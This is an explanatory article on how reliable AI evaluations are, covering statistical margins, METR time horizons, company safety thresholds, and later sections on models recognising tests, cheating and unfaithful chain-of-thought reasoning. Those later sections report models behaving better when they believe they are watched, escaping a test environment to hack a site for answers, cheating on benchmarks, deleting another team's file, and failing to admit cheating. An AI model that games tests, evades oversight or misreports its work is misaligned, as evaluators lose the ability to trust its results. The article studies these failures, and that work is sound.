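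The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from about 46% to 74%. With 200 tasks, it would run from 53% to 67%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks, which is expensive when each task needs its own simulated network.

The true margin can be wider if several tasks involve the same program. A model that understands the program may pass them all, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

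Differences between models are uncertain too. If a second model passes 35 of the same 50 tasks, it leads by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin falls to about 13 points, which is still too large to show that the second model is better.

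These calculations don't account for weak elicitation or badly chosen tasks. A larger sample of the wrong tasks makes the estimate more precise, but it still measures the wrong thing.

### Comparing people with and without the model

A model might correctly answer an alarming question whose answer anyone could have found with a search engine. To measure what the model adds, researchers run *uplift studies*. They randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other only the internet. Experts then mark the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

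Oversight researchers often make a similar comparison. Recchia and colleagues, for example, tested people with and without a chat model. But weapons researchers can't ask participants to carry out the real task. Participants instead write a plan or do a harmless laboratory exercise, and someone has to judge what their success would mean in practice.

These studies need a lot of people. Say each group has 50 members, and 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it. The standard error of the difference is:

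√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.086

The estimated uplift is 10 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 27. Narrowing the margin of error to ±5 points would take roughly 570 people in each group. A small study that finds "no significant uplift" may therefore have missed a real one.

The result also depends on who takes part. Beginners may not know which of the model's suggestions to trust, and experts may not need them. Participants with little practice using AI will get less out of the model than a determined user would after several months, which is another form of the elicitation problem.

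### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies decide in advance which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

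In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed both models above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly. Shevlane and colleagues wanted something much like this, with test results determining who gets access and under what restrictions.

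Three weeks later, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 between the same two thresholds, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Naming specific weaknesses is more informative than reporting a low overall score, because outsiders can look for the same weaknesses in the next model.

The company still defines the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results, and it can also change the threshold. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for new chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research. A reader comparing two models that are both "below the threshold" should check that the threshold is the same.

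Outside evaluators provide a partial check. When METR (2026) assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, it had ten business days of access and ran a few tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR discloses these arrangements, but its agreement with Anthropic's assessment is weaker evidence than a fully independent test would provide.

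### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap in hacking ability?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, saying its hacking skills were a leap over those of earlier models. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in software from *exploiting* it, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

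Epoch AI combined the exploitation benchmark scores into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so the model was fairly clearly ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

Some of the sceptics had been misled by comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic released to its partners. Many of the tests were also saturated, which hid the difference between the two models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute has built progressively harder tests since 2023 so that they don't fall behind the models in this way.

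A benchmark's highest possible score can be below 100%. In one benchmark, models try to exploit 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow the required attack. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks, so a model that scored 52% would have reached 80% of the estimated maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws looked more dramatic but was harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. There was no comparison group with the same budget and an older model, as there would have been in an uplift study.

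The nearest thing to one was curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That could still matter a lot in practice, because people have to check every report.

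### Do high scores carry over to real work?

Benchmarks can overstate a model's usefulness as well as hide its strengths. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models towards them. They instead gave models the kind of work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used six models and 11 tasks, and that the best models scored 65% on average.

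Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research work, they tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings, which may explain why work can earn most of the marks and still not be good enough to use.

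The tasks were few and came from a single employer, so the exact scores are weak evidence about other jobs. The result is still relevant to whether AI can take over research, because research requires judgement about what matters. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

### Why is it so hard to show that a capability is absent?

One success shows that a model can do a task, as long as the answer wasn't in its training data and it didn't cheat the scoring. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tools were poor, that the evaluator gave up too soon, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

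Chance is another possibility. When a model fails all ten attempts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, because the formula is meant for large samples. A direct calculation is more useful. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row with probability:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that fails a task ten times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about one in four. Lowering that limit to 1% would take roughly 300 failures in a row.

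In an example from Epoch AI's review, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and three of the twenty succeeded, all three successes would belong to a given model about one time in ten by chance. The comparison with any single rival is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, though the failure of all the others makes luck a less likely explanation. The three successes do show that Mythos Preview can complete the simulated attack.

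Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated what an evaluator can conclude about a longer campaign when an agent fails every test. In their example, the agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps, and the evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing all four. The results support that claim for at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

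The difference is so large because an agent that keeps its progress doesn't have to succeed at every step in a single run. It can retry each step until it works, then move on to the next. Many real tasks allow this. For example, an agent that has written half a program still has that half if the next part fails. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at each step in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

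It can also be hard to set an upper limit on what the strongest models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

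METR's November summary on Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) described the model as a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR's main evidence was one research task and information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. After its June tests, METR had written that a limit based on testing alone would require more hard tasks, and each new model makes such tasks harder to find.

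## What does a model's time horizon measure, and how far can it be trusted?

The shortage of hard tasks also affects METR's best-known measurement, the *time horizon*, which expresses a model's ability as an amount of human work. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* argues that AI agents usually had the skills for each step of a job but went wrong when they had to string many steps together. Longer tasks should therefore be harder for them, and METR found that the time a person needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

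### From human times to a curve

METR calculates a time horizon as follows:

1. It hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the model, and times them on each task.
2. It combines the successful times using the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If nobody has produced a usable time, an expert estimates one.
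3. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and an automatic check passes or fails each attempt.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve becomes a straight line if success is expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. Suppose the line for one model is:

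log-odds of success = 6 − log₂(task length in minutes)

For a 64-minute task, log₂ of the length is 6 and the log-odds are 0, which means a 50% chance of success, so the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of ln 4, about 1.39. Log₂ of the task length is then 6 − 1.39 = 4.61, so the 80% horizon is just under 25 minutes. This model should succeed about 95% of the time on eight-minute tasks and 12% of the time on tasks lasting a little over four hours.

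METR fits both the height and the slope of the line for each model. If the line were 12 − 2 × log₂(minutes), the 50% horizon would still be 64 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be almost 40. This difference matters to a company that needs reliable work, but the headline figure doesn't show it.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can run by itself. The questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* correct this misreading and several others. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model that rewrote the log-in code ran for an hour, but a person might have needed days for the same job.

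METR's idea of a thousand-hour task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

A model's success rate of about 50% near its horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model that fails a task may fail again if a user retries it.

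The model is compared with competent newcomers. METR's testers have about five years' experience on average, but they have never seen the code before. An engineer who maintains the log-in system might need half an hour for a task that takes a tester two hours. An eight-hour horizon is therefore less than a day's work for an employee who knows the code. However, the testers also have an incentive to work quickly. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR pays them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else, and says this pushes the times towards a lower bound.

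Finally, the tasks are tidy. METR rates each one on sixteen kinds of "messiness" common in real work. The average score is 3.2, and no task scores above 8. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. This difference matters for work like the log-in change, which passed its tests.

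### Measurements from 2025 to November 2026

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, as *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the old versions were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

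The new tasks changed the estimates for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With older models lower and newer ones higher, recent progress looked faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
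| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different trends. The table also shows a faster pace in recent years with either set of tasks.

A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of the new set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was much too low. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with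 its current tasks.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

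That is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days that METR reported in January. The update supports the faster recent trend but doesn't show a further acceleration. METR's original doubling time was seven months, not the four months that news reports called "original" when they compared it with the new figure. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

### Too few long tasks

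A curve can show the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% only if the model fails a good number of tasks. The forum version of Cotra's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, mentions that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The remaining failures strongly affect where the curve crosses 50%, and replacing a few tasks could move that point by hours.

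The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that its author contributed. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

METR has mainly responded by collecting more and longer tasks. The tasks it added in January helped somewhat. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But models improved faster than METR could add tasks, and no task in the January set takes longer than 30 hours.

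### How much do METR's own choices matter?

In March 2026, METR published a detailed review of what could change its estimates. It had just found a mistake in its own calculation, an extra term that made the curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The review put sizes on the remaining sources of uncertainty:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
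| --- | --- |
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two, up or down |
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually small, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps down 30%, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The shape of the curve matters because a logistic curve handles failures on easy tasks badly. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task lasting a few seconds, but models occasionally do. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which can move the point where it crosses 50% to a longer task length.

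METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The real model's 80% horizon was therefore a little over one hour, far below the 12 hours people usually quote.

METR tried about ten other curves and methods. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. Most lowered the 50% horizon, but the results generally stayed within the wide confidence intervals METR had already published. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions on tasks left out of the calculation. METR (2026) had said in January that a more flexible curve would be better, but that it wanted its method to be easy to understand.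 It had treated the 80% figure mostly as an extra check.

Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from four machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5, so a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR thinks the scores look legitimate, rather than a result of seeing the answers in training, because Opus 4.6 is strong on similar tasks elsewhere. Anthropic also told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

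Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual testers' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times probably include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers on a test probably include people who were lucky. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models. As a rough check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as lasting exactly eight, and recent models' horizons fell by only 10–15%.

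### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and lets the relationship between difficulty and human time curve to fit the data.

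The tasks in this set got fairly steadily harder for AI models as the time they took humans increased, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty was nearly flat. METR's chart gives equal space to an increase from 3 to 30 minutes and one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold, but the first was a much easier step for the models.

This changes the estimates most for older models, those with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian also compared their method with one of METR's, and theirs predicted results on held-back tasks better on all 12 measures. METR had tried flexible curves too, but it fitted a separate one for each model, which may be why they didn't help.

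Despite this finding, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own revised horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability quite well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. *BRIDGE* (2026), a separate analysis, found that a linear relationship with the logarithm of human time explains about 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks, which is compatible with the relationship being flat over one stretch.

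The bigger concern is about tasks that METR hadn't yet built. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between task length and difficulty might flatten or steepen again beyond the range they studied, and METR's November update goes well beyond that range. If week-long tasks turned out to be hardly more difficult for AI than two-day ones, horizons would rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

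### What if the human times are wrong?

METR usually treats the time a human needs for a task as known exactly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without this assumption. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could change much more.

If METR's testers were all faster than typical experts, by about as much as one tester usually differs from another, every horizon would be too short by a factor of 2.3, or too long by the same factor if they were all slower. METR's March review implies a similar spread between testers, a factor of about 2.2.

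METR also averages only the times from successful human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. Taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's rough correction for errors in the human times lowers horizons by about 30%, so the two adjustments might partly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do.

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that changes every task's human time by the same factor doesn't change the rate of growth. If the horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, it has doubled four times, or once every four months. If all the human times are half what they should be, the horizon has really risen from 2 hours to 32, which is still four doublings.

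An error in the task times that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling rate. METR may have given the longest tasks to unusually skilled people. If a typical expert would need 32 hours for the tasks listed at 16, and the times for the one-hour tasks are right, the horizon has doubled five times in 16 months, or once every 3.2 months. If a typical expert would need 8 hours for those longest tasks, it has doubled three times, or once every 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether more skilled people were given the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data.

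### Tasks that need judgement

All these corrections concern tasks that can be checked automatically. METR's November update also included work that requires judgement and is relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Calling the designs not useful doesn't show how close the best ones came, and two tasks can't establish a trend. But METR designs evaluations itself, so its staff should be good judges of whether a design would help them.

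The results fit other evidence that models may be improving faster on work that is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, none met the standard for an employee. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a computer can mark, and METR has mostly measured tasks of this kind.

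The time a task takes humans may not be a useful scale for some other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which human time was only weakly related to AI success on questions about videos. They also cite another group's similar finding for a broad range of economically valuable tasks. Where the relationship is that weak, a time horizon has little meaning, no matter how many tasks the evaluator collects.

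In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work inside AI companies. The 80% horizons that people had extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason to be wary of extrapolation, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements were wrong by that much. The extrapolated horizons were estimates based on a different index of AI ability, and 80% horizons are especially sensitive to the shape of the curve. The companies' own research is also much messier than METR's tasks, so METR's earlier findings would suggest a large gap.

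### Which conclusions survive?

The best-supported conclusion is that AI models' ability to complete well-specified software tasks has grown exponentially, and faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019. This conclusion doesn't depend on the logistic curve. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a commenter pointed out that many other curves produce the same exponential trend, in reply to a critic who thought the confidence intervals were too wide for reliable conclusions. A recent doubling time of roughly three to five months is a reasonable summary, unless the human times for long tasks have errors that those for short tasks don't.

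The horizon of any single model is much less certain. In the January set, GPT-5's interval ran from 117 to 480 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 170 to 729, so the horizons alone don't firmly establish which model is better. Errors of this size affect estimates of when models will reach a given horizon less than they seem to. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, correcting the error would move the date by only about four months.

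That calculation works only while the trend continues, and we can't tell from the data whether it will. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to the January version of METR's data. All four fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR has said that exponential growth fitted its original data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and that it had seen no sign of a slowdown. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but much weaker support for a forecast several years ahead.

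A forecast for software tasks also doesn't carry over to research as a whole. If real research were simply 33 times harder for AI, it would trail software by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the delay could be much longer.

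## Can tests and written reasoning be taken at face value?

A time horizon assumes that the model tried to solve each task and did so by fair means, and a test of a model's tendencies assumes that it behaves the same way elsewhere. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, worked out what has to be true for each kind of test to be reliable:

| Kind of test | What has to be true | What it can measure |
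| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the model a task and see what it does | The model isn't gaming the test | Capability and propensity |
| First train the model on the task using rewards | The model doesn't avoid the task during training | Capability |
| First train the model on examples like the test questions | The model can't interfere with how training changes it | Capability |
| Study the model's inner workings | Unclear, because nobody can yet measure how well they understand a model | Both, in principle |

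The second condition matters because rewards can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. If a model never attempts the task, it will look incapable even if it isn't. Training on examples avoids this problem because the examples already contain successes. Hubinger thinks a model would need very detailed knowledge of its own training to interfere with it, so he expects the third kind of test to work until models are well beyond human ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats mundane failures as the bigger concern. For example, the best way for a model to do a task might be one that no human would use, so training it to imitate people could understate its ability.

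To find out what a model tends to do, the evaluator has to use the first kind of test, giving the original model an opportunity to misbehave and seeing what happens. The two tests that involve training don't show this. Hubinger doesn't expect the first kind to be reliable for advanced models, because a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over.

### Can models recognise a test?

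Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use, an ability they call *evaluation awareness*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which means that it would give a randomly chosen test transcript a higher probability than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark of the same ability.

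A score of 0.83 wouldn't let a model pick out tests reliably in everyday use, where they are rare. Suppose it flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is a test. The share of flagged conversations that really are tests is:

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 999) ≈ 0.4%

A model trying to look safe wouldn't need to identify tests accurately. It could behave well whenever it detected any sign of one, and Hubinger argues that a model this cautious would be very hard to fool. However, it would also behave well in most real conversations.

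Needham and colleagues told the models to look for tests. Other researchers count how often a model brings up testing unprompted. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo Research's work, Hobbhahn (2025) compared an early and a late version of one model from the same reinforcement learning run. The early version showed evaluation awareness 2% of the time and the late version 20.6%.

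The rate was much higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which reports its findings on several new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The 20.6% and the 96% come from different models in different tests, so they don't show how fast awareness is rising. The 96% also counts every run in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it was convinced.

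### What suspicion does to a good result

Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test but writes in 96 of them that it might be being tested. If all 100 runs are good evidence about real use, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 3% of the time. If only the four runs where it didn't mention a test count, that limit rises to about 53%, because a model that misbehaves 53% of the time would still get through four runs without misbehaving about one time in twenty. Even those four runs may not be good evidence, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

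None of this proves that the model would behave worse outside the test. It might suspect that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. It might also be suspicious in real use, in which case its good behaviour in tests would carry over. A high rate of suspicion in tests therefore means little until someone measures the rate in real use.

Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being evaluated, and less when researchers added it. This is much better evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. It shows that some models in 2025 behaved better because they believed they were being tested, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in the models of late 2026.

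In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model pressed a developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better when researchers tested them, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. The models would behave well in either case, so running the same test again won't settle the disagreement.

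A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its bad behaviour look more innocent than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a test can do real damage.

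### How cheating inflates a score

A model can also get a misleadingly good result by *cheating*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines this as using a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or that lies outside its scope. Cheating resembles reward hacking in training, but here it distorts a measurement. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the incident.

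The effect on scores can be large. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating:

honest passes = 41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%

One model's score was about five times what it earned without cheating. The lower average of 26.1% may understate ability, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. Average ability on these tasks is probably between 26.1% and 41.5%.

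Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. The rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. An evaluator therefore has to check what the model did, and how much cheating they find depends on how thorough the check is. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark, and acknowledged that its tool could miss cases. The two studies used different models and runs, so better detection may explain only part of the difference.

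In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published rates for 20 models on more ordinary agent tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the method. There are 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. These are some of the rates, averaged over the 25 scenarios:

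| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too big to be luck. Small gaps mean much less, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the Claude models and GPT-6.2 Astra.

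Evaluators can't use these rates to correct scores on other tests, because a model may cheat rarely when tidying a file store and often when searching for a password. Also, cheating raises a score only when it succeeds and nobody notices. The rates are more useful for deciding which scores to check. A high benchmark score from a model that cheats in half of its runs needs much closer inspection before anyone compares it with a score from GPT-6.2 Astra. A low rate doesn't guarantee honesty either, since a model might cheat less because it recognises that it's being tested for cheating.

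Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well. Every model in AISI's analysis sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked about these attempts, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and they called the behavior wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding of the rules. The models also often left the attempts out of the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

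### Testing written reasoning with a hint

The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its *chain of thought*. An evaluator who reads it may learn why the model did something. But training mostly rewards the final answer, so the chain of thought doesn't have to be accurate. Researchers call it *faithful* if it accurately describes what produced the answer.

Nobody can determine a model's real reasons by inspecting its network, so researchers supply a reason themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

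Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was "A". In another, the person asking suggested an answer. Both hints made the models more likely to choose the hinted answer, and the models wrote plausible arguments for it even when it was wrong. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy the most, by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported biased answers, only one mentioned the hint.

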